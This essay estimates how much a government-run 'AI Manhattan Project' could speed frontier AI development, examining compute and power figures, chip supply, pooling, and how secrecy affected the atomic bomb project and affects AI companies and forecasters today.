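The Congressional Research Service puts spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo at 0.4 percent of GDP in their peak years. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an estimate for Epoch AI, uses 0.8 percent for the Apollo years because it counts all of NASA's spending, including satellites, planetary probes and aircraft research. Apollo cost $3.0 billion in 1966, when the economy was a little under $800 billion. NASA's total spending that year was about $5.9 billion according to federal budget records, but the Congressional Research Service gives $4.5 billion, which would be about 0.6 percent of GDP. The right benchmark for a single project is 0.4 percent, or roughly $130 billion a year in today's economy, compared with about $270 billion for the 0.8 percent figure.

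Estimates of AI's share also differ because they count different things. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts American investment in data centres, computers and communications equipment at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Some of that is office and telephone equipment that companies would have bought anyway, so Furman also measures spending above its 2015–2022 trend, which had reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 1.4 percent for the first quarter, up from 0.7 percent before the boom. Its method produces a slightly higher figure because it subtracts the past trend only for computers and counts all data-centre construction.

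*The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) instead uses the capital spending of the large cloud companies, which includes what they build abroad and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

| Spending | Period | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Peak year | 0.4% |
| Apollo alone | 1966 | 0.4% |
| All of NASA | 1966 | 0.8% |
| Large cloud companies' capital spending | 2025 | 1.4% |
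| AI data centres in the US (Epoch AI) | Early 2026 | 1.4% |
| Data centres and equipment above trend (Furman) | Third quarter of 2026 | 1.3% |
| All data centres, computers and communications equipment (Furman) | 2026 | 2.5% |
| Large cloud companies' capital spending, forecast | 2027 | 3.1% |

Even the lowest figure for AI spending is more than three times the share of GDP that went to the atomic bomb. The trillions of dollars that Aschenbrenner discusses would also exceed the bomb's share, but analysts expect cloud companies to spend roughly a trillion dollars a year, about 3 percent of GDP, from 2027 anyway.

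### How Epoch AI arrived at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Berg and Ho estimated that an American national project could carry out a training run of up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the largest run at the time of their estimate (xAI's Grok 3, at an estimated 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP) and about 10,000 times GPT-4's. They assumed that the project would take over private companies' compute and have plenty of political support, and they looked mainly at physical limits.

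One of their two calculations starts from a budget and multiplies these numbers together:

- $244 billion a year, which was 0.8 percent of GDP in 2025.
- 3.99, for three years of spending. It is 1 + 1.3 + 1.3², because a dollar buys about 30 percent more computing each year.
- 0.8, because a fifth of the money goes on things other than hardware.
- 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second per dollar, the price of computing on Nvidia's H100 chip. This works out at about $45,000 a chip.
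- 8.64 million seconds, or 100 days.
- 0.4 for utilisation, the fraction of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves.
- 2, because chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

The product is 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, from hardware equal to about 17 million H100s. The arithmetic is correct, but the schedule is tight, because a 100-day run that ends in December 2027 has to begin in September and can't use chips that arrive after it starts.

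The other calculation starts from Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho estimated that the United States already had AI hardware worth $99 billion after depreciation, and projected further purchases of about $230 billion a year. Together these would equal 27 million H100s, which they said could do 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. But 27 million chips would do only about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the utilisation and number format used in the budget calculation. To reach 3 × 10²⁹, they would have to run at about 65 percent of their top speed, a rate that is hard to achieve in a very large run. The headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is still reasonable.

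But companies would buy those 27 million chips even without a government project. Berg and Ho point out that their Apollo-sized budget is in line with the trend in Nvidia's sales, which means that the project would mostly replace private purchases and add few chips to the total. The time the project saves therefore has to come from how it uses the chips.

A simple formula shows how much time that is. If the compute in the largest training runs grows by a factor of g each year, a project with m times as much compute as the leading company is ahead by

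years gained = ln(m) / ln(g)

Berg and Ho assumed that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year (g = 4). At that rate, a run 500 times larger than Grok 3 would come about four and a half years after it, in the middle of 2029, so reaching that size by the end of 2027 would be a little under two years early. They estimated that pooling compute would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much, which is about one year's growth. The rest of the gain seems to come from putting an unusually large share of the pooled chips into a single run.

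### Checking the power figure

Berg and Ho wrote that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), somewhat more than New York City's average draw of 5.7. An H100 server holds eight chips and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so before any adjustment the total is

27 million ÷ 8 × 10.2 kW ≈ 34.4 GW

In their notes, they add 10 percent for cooling and other overheads, which brings the total to 37.9 GW. They then multiply by the utilisation of 0.4, which cuts the total to about 15 GW. They also assume that chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, which roughly halves that figure.

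The utilisation adjustment looks like a mistake. Utilisation measures how much arithmetic a chip does compared with its top speed, but a chip waiting for data still draws much of its full power. Without the adjustment, the project needs about 18.5 GW. Servers training AI models usually draw somewhat less than their rated maximum, so the average might be nearer 15 GW, but the builders would still have to supply enough power for the peaks.

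The efficiency assumption has proved more accurate. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every 7 months since August 2024, and the record for power has doubled every 10 months. At those rates, capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year and power about 2.3-fold, so the largest sites get about 43 percent more computing from each watt every year. Halving the total is still slightly optimistic, because it assumes two years of improvement across nearly the whole fleet, when many of the chips would be older.

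The estimate is similar for current hardware. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips at about 142 kilowatts. Each chip does roughly 2.5 times the arithmetic of an H100, so the rack draws about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.3 for an H100. A fleet of 27 million H100-equivalents would draw 23 GW including overheads. The requirement is therefore probably between 18 and 24 GW, depending on how many chips are newer than the GB300, which would make the published figure too low by a factor of two and a half to three.

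The corrected figure of 18.5 GW changes one of Berg and Ho's conclusions. They thought gas plants already planned for 2027, with 8.8 GW of capacity, could supply the whole project, but those plants would cover less than half of it. They also suggested expanding a planned site at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania with electricity requisitioned from nearby power stations, and thought local people would barely notice. At 18.5 GW people would certainly notice, because the project would have to take about 10 percent of Texas's generating capacity or nearly 30 percent of Pennsylvania's. The project could instead spread the chips over several sites, though training across them is harder. Berg and Ho chose a single site as the worst case for power.

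The obstacle to supplying the electricity is time rather than cost. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, of which only $0.4 billion is for extra power infrastructure. Epoch AI had earlier found that power plants larger than 3 gigawatts take around five years to build, though Berg and Ho expected government backing to shorten this considerably.

Van Nieuwerburgh's prices lead to nearly the same estimate as the budget calculation. Spending $244 billion a year for three years comes to $732 billion, which would pay for about 89 such campuses. They would hold the equivalent of about 19 million H100s and could do about 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, close to Berg and Ho's 1.2 × 10²⁹. They would also draw nearly 18 GW of power.

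### The same comparison at the end of 2026

Four companies expect to spend about as much in 2026 as the imaginary project would have spent in three years, which was $732 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720–740 billion for the year. They spent over $210 billion of that in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

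Nvidia's sales have also passed the 2025 projection. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the company's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centres. At that rate, data-centre revenue would be about $430 billion a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States. If that share holds for current sales, American data centres are buying about $310 billion of Nvidia hardware a year, compared with the average of $230 billion that Berg and Ho projected. This excludes Google's own chips, the TPUs, whose shipments from the manufacturer Broadcom doubled in a single quarter.

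If the government now added a budget the size of NASA's in 1966, 0.8 percent of GDP, to what companies already spend, total spending would rise by about three-fifths on Furman's above-trend measure and by about a third on the broader one. Additions to the world's AI computing capacity have been growing about 2.5 times a year, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Using the formula above with g at 2.5, the extra money would be worth four to six months of that growth. A budget at the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent would be worth two to four months. These are upper limits because they assume chipmakers could turn all the extra money into extra chips at the same price.

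The largest training runs have grown much less than the budgets. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that some could have used more, and guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the first Fable model and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027. If these guesses are about right, Anthropic's largest models so far have used far less than the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP that the long-run trend suggests for 2026.

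A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is small for current data centres. One of the 200-megawatt campuses Van Nieuwerburgh describes could finish it in about two weeks at 16-bit precision. Anthropic could therefore have trained much bigger models, but presumably found better uses for its chips, such as experiments, further rounds of reinforcement learning and serving customers.

If a company with every reason to build the best model doesn't concentrate its chips in one enormous run, a state project might not gain much from doing so either, which weakens that part of Epoch AI's two-year gain. But a state project would have somewhat different incentives. Large models are expensive to run for millions of customers, while a government that wanted only a few copies of a very capable model could accept the cost of running them. Forecasters should probably keep some of the second year of that gain, but with much less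 confidence than in 2025.

### Chips and memory

A government can buy more chips only if factories can make them, and at the end of 2026 factories are struggling to keep up with demand. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data quickly. The Federal Reserve (2026) described this memory as an increasingly binding constraint. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70 percent of the world's main computer memory and an even larger share of the high-bandwidth kind. Samsung's Kim Jaejune expects the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*, which puts the company's profit margin at a record 72 percent. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that memory prices have climbed with data-centre investment. A government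 that entered this market with another $270 billion would probably push prices up much further before it got many more chips.

Priority orders under the Defense Production Act would do little to increase the supply of computing hardware, because most of it comes from abroad. Furman assumes that close to 90 percent of the computers going into data centres are imports. The US government can tell Nvidia whom to supply first, but it can't order a Korean memory plant or a Taiwanese chip factory to expand. It could offer to pay for the expansion and wait a few years.

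The United States could also keep chips that would otherwise go abroad. If it receives 72 percent of the world's AI compute, diverting the rest would increase its supply by at most 39 percent, about as much as four months of growth at current rates. In practice the gain would be smaller, because China makes some of its own chips and the United States would be taking many of the others from its allies. Berg and Ho also warn that a government is most likely to start a national project in a crisis, such as a war over Taiwan, when chip supply would be least secure.

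### How much pooling would gain now

Pooling compute is the most valuable thing a state could still do, because it doesn't depend on chip factories. The gain depends on the leading developer's current share of the chips, which is hard to estimate. Amazon accounts for about 30 percent of the four companies' expected capital spending in 2026, so the four combined would have about 3.3 times as much as Amazon alone. This probably understates the gain, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent from several cloud companies, and neither has all of Amazon's chips. If the leading developer controls a fifth of the pool, the whole pool is five times what it has now, which is the top of Epoch AI's 2025 range.

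The table shows the time gained at two rates of growth, 2.5 times a year for additions to all AI compute and 3.3 times a year for the largest site. "Half" means the project takes only half of the chips the leading developer doesn't already have.

| Chips taken from others | Multiple of the leader's compute | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.3 | 12 to 16 months |
| All | 5 | 16 to 21 months |
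| Half | 2.2 | 8 to 10 months |
| Half | 3 | 11 to 14 months |

Taking half the chips seems more realistic. Companies use many of them to select the posts and adverts people see, answer paying users' questions or run software for other businesses, and a government that switched all of this off would anger many voters. Berg and Ho's estimate of about one year therefore still looks right. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Similar figures from its rivals would narrow the range by showing how many chips are available for development.

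The pooled chips would not work as one big computer, because software that runs well on Nvidia's chips needs a lot of rewriting for Google's TPUs or Amazon's chips, and the hardware is spread across many places. Epoch AI tracks 86 sites that together hold only an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. These problems matter more for a single training run than for small experiments, which can run anywhere. A merged project would therefore probably get more from its extra chips by running many more experiments at once than by training one gigantic model.

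### Work that has to happen in order

More chips speed up only the work that researchers can do in parallel. Before a very large run, they train smaller models to check that the method works at each scale, and they need the results of one test to design the next. Berg and Ho call this a challenge for their own estimate, and think it may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and effort than expected.

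If a fraction s of the development time is work of this kind and the rest speeds up in proportion to compute, then m times the compute makes the whole effort faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/m)

If half of a project's time goes to work that more computing power can't speed up, tripling its compute makes it go 1.5 times as fast, and no number of extra chips could make it go more than twice as fast. If that share is a quarter, tripling the compute makes it go twice as fast. Nobody has a good estimate of the share for frontier AI. AI systems that write code and check results quickly should reduce it, but they can't make a 100-day training run finish in a week unless there are enough chips for that as well.

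The same limit applies to Epoch AI's headline figure. Going from 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10²⁹ takes nearly three tenfold increases. If each needed six months, including a 100-day run and time to study the result, a project that started in January 2027 would finish in the middle of 2028, even if it had all its chips on the first day. It could finish sooner by taking bigger steps, as Groves did when he skipped the pilot plants, but the largest run would be more likely to fail.

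Companies may also decide to slow down. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who has proposed that developers agree on limits for prediction error and other measures, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If the companies did this and a state project didn't, the state would be faster mainly because of the companies' restraint, not its own buying power.

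### Power, permits and a market fall

Using government authority to speed up power and permits is more promising than using it to buy chips. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its expected capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity, so at least one rich company has more money than it can spend on schedule. A government could approve power lines faster, open federal land or use its priority powers for electrical equipment. But companies already build quickly. Epoch AI reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and Berg and Ho note that xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months. The government could also take these steps for private companies without taking over their research, which would bring most of the benefit without the disruption.

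The state's financial advantage would return if investors lost confidence. Van Nieuwerburgh expects capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to exceed their combined operating cash flow. The companies increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private credit, which can hide how much debt depends on a few AI tenants and on chips that quickly become outdated. Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth, but this offers little reassurance beyond the next year or so.

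Slok warns that spending that rises by 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year could fall at a similar pace. If it did, a government would need a budget larger than NASA's at its peak just to replace what companies had cut in the first year. Furman's simulation suggests that the end of the boom would reduce growth by about half a percentage point the following year, well short of a recession, so Congress might not see an emergency.

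Even so, government money would speed up AI most during a slump. Chip and memory makers would have spare capacity, so a large order would bring more chips instead of higher prices, and the state could buy half-finished data centres cheaply. But it would have to act while AI looked disappointing, and the energy programmes are a discouraging precedent because their budgets fell along with the oil price.

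## How secrecy changes speed, and how long secrets last

A government that took over frontier AI development would almost certainly classify much of it. Aschenbrenner wants a state project largely because he thinks companies can't protect their models from Chinese spies. Secrecy slows research by keeping researchers from talking to each other, but it slows rivals too, because they can't copy the work. It also makes the pace harder to predict, because forecasters have less evidence of how far the work has got.

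Forecasts of when AGI will arrive should separate secrecy's effect on the leader from its effect on rivals. If secrecy delays a leading American project by three months and a Chinese rival by a year, the American lead grows by nine months, but AGI arrives three months later.

### Compartmentalisation in the bomb project

Compartmentalisation, which means giving each worker only the information the task requires, began before Groves took over the atomic bomb project. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the National Defense Research Committee adopted the armed forces' security rules in 1940, which required compartmentalisation. Groves enforced it more strictly. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without his permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Groves thought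 this made the work faster as well as more secure, because people would concentrate on their own tasks.

Szilard thought compartmentalisation had seriously delayed the project. In February 1944 he wrote *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, notes that blamed a ban in autumn 1940 on free discussion between research groups. He and Fermi were studying chain reactions at Columbia University, where the chemist Harold Urey was working on separating uranium isotopes. After the ban the two groups had too little contact, and neither realised that a fairly small amount of uranium-235 would make a bomb. British physicists who could discuss both subjects did realise it, and the Americans learned of it from them in mid-1941. If Szilard was right, compartmentalisation may have prolonged the period of indecision by more than half a year.

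But two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had made the crucial British calculation by March 1940, when the Columbia groups could still talk freely. The Americans had missed it before the ban, so the ban at most prolonged the oversight.

Szilard also believed that better-informed scientists would have found faster and cheaper ways to separate uranium. He gave gaseous diffusion about an even chance of working. It did work, and the United States used it until 2013. Centrifuges eventually proved much more efficient, but they took many more years of engineering, so freer discussion probably would not have produced a better method in time for the war.

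Many of Szilard's other complaints were about authority. He wrote that the project lost four months on an engineering firm, Stone and Webster, which the scientists considered unsuitable from the start. An open project with the same managers could have made the same mistake. But Szilard argued that because the scientists couldn't discuss the whole problem, they couldn't put a joint opinion on record, and the managers had nothing reliable on which to base their decisions.

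*Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman's memoir of the project, describes a clearer case of harm. Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring the uranium-235 in its samples despite repeated instructions from Los Alamos, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting, against Army policy. He saw workers wheeling round a tank of uranium solution, and they planned to handle enriched uranium the same way. The Army knew how much dry uranium a bomb needed and assumed that the plant would never hold that much in one place. Nobody at the plant knew that water slows neutrons down, so that a far smaller amount in solution can start a chain reaction.

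Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, sent Feynman to Oak Ridge to explain the danger. A colonel took five minutes to decide to let the engineers learn how neutrons behave, and they began to redesign the plant. Feynman thought the plant would otherwise have blown up. A burst of lethal radiation seems more likely than a large explosion, but a burst could still have shut part of the plant for a long time.

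Los Alamos was more open. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia where the senior scientists discussed each other's problems. This probably helped in 1944, when the laboratory had to redesign the plutonium bomb and needed theorists, chemists and explosives experts to work together. The redesign took about a year, though it is not known how long it would have taken under stricter rules.

Groves also relaxed security when it would have slowed the project. In 1943 a counterintelligence officer concluded that Oppenheimer might still have Communist connections and suggested several precautions, including replacing him. Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared anyway and later wrote that "speed of accomplishment was paramount", according to the National Counterintelligence Center. The rules therefore probably delayed the project less than they would have under someone who applied them consistently.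 A peacetime official who expects more blame for a leak than for a delay would have less reason to make exceptions.

### Feynman's computing group

Feynman's best-known example is a group that used IBM punched-card machines to simulate the implosion of a plutonium bomb. The Army had recruited young technicians to run the machines without telling them what the numbers meant. By Feynman's account, they finished three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them the purpose, they finished nine in three months, which he calls nearly ten times as fast.

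Three problems a month is exactly nine times as fast as one every three months. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) provides a check from laboratory histories and other records. Los Alamos National Laboratory gives another figure for the time per calculation.

| Source | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman | 3 problems in 9 months | 9 problems in 3 months | 9 times |
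| Archer | Less than one a month | 12 problems in 4 months | More than 3 times |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | 3 months per calculation | Less than 3 weeks | More than 4 times |

Feynman and Archer agree that the group later finished three problems a month. They differ mainly on the earlier rate, which Feynman puts at one-third of a problem a month and Archer at "less than one", a range that includes Feynman's figure.

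Much of the gain came from running up to three problems at once, on cards of different colours, so that no machine stood idle. If the group always had three in progress and finished three a month, each problem still took a month. Feynman's figures would then mean that each problem went about three times as fast, and that working in parallel accounted for the other factor of three. The "less than three weeks" may be the average gap between results, because Feynman told a colleague at the time that a single problem took much longer.

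Other things changed too. Feynman's predecessor, Stanley Frankel, had become so absorbed in experimenting with the machines that he stopped supervising anyone. Machines that multiplied faster came into use in November 1944, so the staff had worse equipment for part of the slow period. The approaching bomb test also gave everyone a reason to work nights.

The dates partly support Feynman's explanation. He replaced Frankel in January 1945, but Archer thinks Feynman told the technicians their purpose in March, when the group completed nothing. The improvement began in April, which suggests that a new manager wasn't enough. The technicians also came up with many of the improvements themselves, which they could hardly have done without knowing what the calculation was for. Telling them probably sped up the work a good deal, but it doesn't account for the full ninefold increase.

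### When secrecy saves time

Secrecy also kept out people who might have stopped the bomb project. In December 1942, Bush told Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", according to Wellerstein. The early money therefore came from funds that Roosevelt could spend at his own discretion. When members of Congress asked about the project, officials sent them away. One of them, Albert Engel, threatened to raise the matter on the House floor before backing down. In the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Groves recalled advising the war secretary on how to keep a congressman from visiting Oak Ridge.

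A public project whose cost had grown fivefold would have faced at least congressional hearings, and Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider after a proportionally smaller increase. The bomb project might have survived hearings in wartime, but its managers would have lost time preparing for them.

A government could hardly hide an AI project of the same relative size today. It would cost about $130 billion a year, more than the whole American intelligence budget of a little over $100 billion. Congress would have to approve the money, although a few members could do so in secret.

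Several secret aircraft were also quick to build. Lockheed's Skunk Works, a secretive design group, produced its first jet fighter prototype in 143 days in 1943. The group's U-2 spy plane first flew in August 1955, about eight months after President Eisenhower approved it. The group had few people, few reports to write and a customer who made decisions quickly. An open project could in principle have these advantages too, but secrecy gave the managers an excuse to keep other people out of the project.

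Secrecy worked less well for the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft, a highly classified project with a fixed-price contract. The same lack of scrutiny let its managers play down serious problems. The defence secretary cancelled it in January 1991, when it was at least a year late and far over budget, and it never flew. Secrecy seems to save time when the managers are good, but it also seems to delay the discovery of bad management. People also hear more about the secret projects that worked, because officials are slow to declassify failures.

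### What espionage saved the Soviet Union

Despite this security, Soviet spies got deep into the Manhattan Project. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team. In June 1945 he drove to Santa Fe and gave his Soviet contact a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Fuchs needed most of what he knew for his job, so even strict compartmentalisation would have left him with a great deal to pass on.

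The Soviet Union tested a close copy of that bomb on 29 August 1949. In 1951 a US congressional committee estimated that espionage had saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months, and the historian David Holloway estimates that it saved one to two years. These estimates fit the roughly two-year gap before Soviet scientists tested their own design, which was lighter and nearly twice as powerful, in September 1951.

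The Soviet project took four years from August 1945, when Stalin ordered a crash programme. Without spies it would have taken five or six, so the stolen information cut the total by between a fifth and a third. The saving was perhaps smaller than one would expect from having the plans, because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. Its scientists also repeated many of the measurements because they couldn't be sure that the stolen ones were genuine. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), Wellerstein mentions estimates that the Soviet bomb took about 600,000 people, roughly as many as the American project hired.

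The United States itself revealed the most valuable fact about the bomb, that it was possible, by using it on Hiroshima. Within days the government also published Smyth's report, which described the main ways of making the bomb's fissile material. TIME's *All Over Again* reported that senators were still arguing over who should guard the secret while scientists were telling them there was no secret to guard.

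An AI model would be much easier to steal in a usable form than an atomic bomb was. A trained model is a set of files containing its parameters, called weights, and anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model almost at once. The Soviet Union, by contrast, needed four years to turn its stolen plans into a bomb. Stealing the weights would save a rival the whole cost of training that model, but would give it only part of what it needed to train the next one.

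### How soon companies learn each other's secrets

Commercial secrets leak even without spies. In a study published in 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American companies how quickly their rivals found out about new technology. Rivals typically knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and they generally had detailed information on how it worked within about a year of its development. Information leaked through employees who changed jobs, through suppliers and customers, at conferences, and when competitors took products apart.

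A company that knows how a rival's product works still has to make its own. In an earlier study of 48 products, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitators took on average about 70 percent as long as the original developers and spent about 65 percent as much. The time saving of about 30 percent is within the range for the Soviet bomb, though the two cases are too different for the agreement to mean much.

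Mansfield's survey relied on what companies believed about their rivals, and it is more than 40 years old. AI researchers change employers often, and California, where many of them work, doesn't enforce agreements that stop them joining a competitor. AI secrets therefore probably leak faster than a chemical company's did in 1985. A government project could slow the leaks by restricting whom its staff worked for next, but some of the best researchers might then refuse to join.

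### The cost of wartime secrecy orders

A study of American patents gives some idea of how government-imposed secrecy affects private inventors. During the Second World War the patent office ordered applicants to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, about one in 25 applications. These included inventions in radar, synthetic rubber and cryptography. Applicants couldn't disclose an invention or obtain a patent until the office lifted the order. It lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945.

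Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to estimate the effect on later inventions. Simply comparing secret patents with others would mislead, because officials had picked out the more important inventions and later patents cited these more often. Gross relied instead on the fact that an application from 1940 could stay secret for about five years, while one from 1945 stayed secret for months. The estimate is

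effect = (S₁₉₄₅ − N₁₉₄₅) − (S₁₉₄₀ − N₁₉₄₀)

where S is the share of secret patents that later patents cited, N is the same share for other patents in the same technical class, and the subscript is the year of filing. Subtracting N removes differences between classes and years. Subtracting the 1940 gap removes the greater importance of secret inventions, provided that officials used the same standard throughout the war. Gross found little sign that the standard had changed.

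Among companies outside the government's research effort, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, which makes it more likely that secrecy caused the difference. The gap was clearest in citations from patents filed three or four years later, and then it faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions, because other inventors eventually built on the secret work but started late.

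Companies that received many secrecy orders also shifted their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without a government contract. Secrecy seems to have delayed products too. Gross searched DuPont's catalogues for new chemical terms and found that almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949, the difference between these and other new terms had disappeared.

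But secrecy had no detectable effect on later citations for companies under contract to the government's wartime research office. This may be because these contractors could ask for permission to share secret inventions with others who needed them. If so, the outcome for AI would depend a lot on who was inside the state project. Researchers inside it might keep building on each other's work, while universities and smaller companies outside would fall behind. Their falling behind would affect the arrival date less if most of the important ideas already came from the companies the government had absorbed.

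Patent citations are an indirect measure of follow-on work. Patent examiners added most of them in this period, and they link related inventions without showing that one inventor learned from another. The patent office started printing citations only in 1947, so any earlier follow-on work is missing. The study can show that secrecy held back follow-on work, but not how many months a large project would lose.

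The orders did keep inventions out of public view. Gross traced technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents and found that their use in other patents and in books jumped only in 1945. This is good evidence that the public didn't learn the secrets, but it can't rule out that spies did, because spies wouldn't have published what they found. Gross also left out the Manhattan Project's patents, the ones foreign governments most wanted.

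### What AI companies keep to themselves

AI companies used to publish most of what they learned. This had clearly changed by March 2023, when OpenAI left the model's size, training compute and data out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In 2025 and 2026, the leading American companies published test scores and safety evaluations for new models, but seldom enough detail for anyone to reproduce the models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have been more open and often release their models' weights.

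Even so, the secrets haven't lasted long. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it said the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but hid the model's full reasoning and withheld most of the method. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its weights and a description of how it was trained. That was much sooner than Mansfield's year. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models, so part of the gain may have come from copying. Everyone had also learned from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, as with the bomb.

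The gaps between developers are small as well. Anthropic and OpenAI are about level on Epoch AI's index. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models with downloadable weights were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, and at the end of 2026 the gap is still a matter of months. These gaps show only indirectly how long secrets last. Rivals also lag because they have fewer chips, which makes secrecy look more effective than it is. But companies keep their newest models to themselves for a while, so outsiders are further behind than public models suggest.

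AI companies have also had outright leaks. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model appeared online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers. A year later American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. In 2026 a leak revealed that Anthropic had a new tier of models, larger than any it had sold before.

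Stricter secrecy helps a project only if it delays rivals by more than it slows the project's own work. Suppose that the remaining work on AGI takes three years, that rivals now learn each important method after four months, and that strict security would lengthen this to a year. The extra security would add at most eight months to the project's lead. If it slowed the project by 10 percent, the work would take 3.6 months longer, and the project could still gain on its rivals. A slowdown of about 22 percent would cancel the gain. Nobody knows how large the slowdown would be, but Feynman's experience suggests that it could exceed 22 percent in groups whose members don't know what they are working on.

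### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

The secrecy of commercial AI already makes forecasting harder. For its November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, METR had access to much private data. Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and METR could disclose the removals. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in edits "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

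METR could still publish its conclusion that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range for this speedup as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which means a year's progress at the old rate would take about four to nine months. Outsiders can't narrow the range themselves because they can't see the redacted evidence, although seeing it might not help them much. METR reports that many of the redacted items had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine them.

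An earlier public statement by Anthropic was accurate but easy to misread. In August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the central estimate in the private version of the same report was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A reader might have taken the public wording to mean 1.5.

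The difference mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, had also relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that outsiders couldn't examine.

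Some people try to work out the pace from what companies do publish. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used a figure for Anthropic's code output in the second quarter of 2026. If researchers spend a share f of their time on coding and nothing else can go faster, then even instant coding raises their total output by at most

1 / (1 − f)

If staff spend half their time coding, AI that speeds up only the coding can at most double their output. A much bigger rise therefore suggests that AI is helping with the rest of the work too, or that the extra code is less useful. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looks at revenue. Across the frontier companies other than Google, it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue is harder to hide than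 research, but it also depends on prices and how quickly customers adopt new products.

A classified project would probably deprive forecasters of all this information. It would have no revenue and no reason to publish its code output. METR sees private data only because companies agree to show it. A government could give outside evaluators security clearances, but they couldn't tell forecasters what they found.

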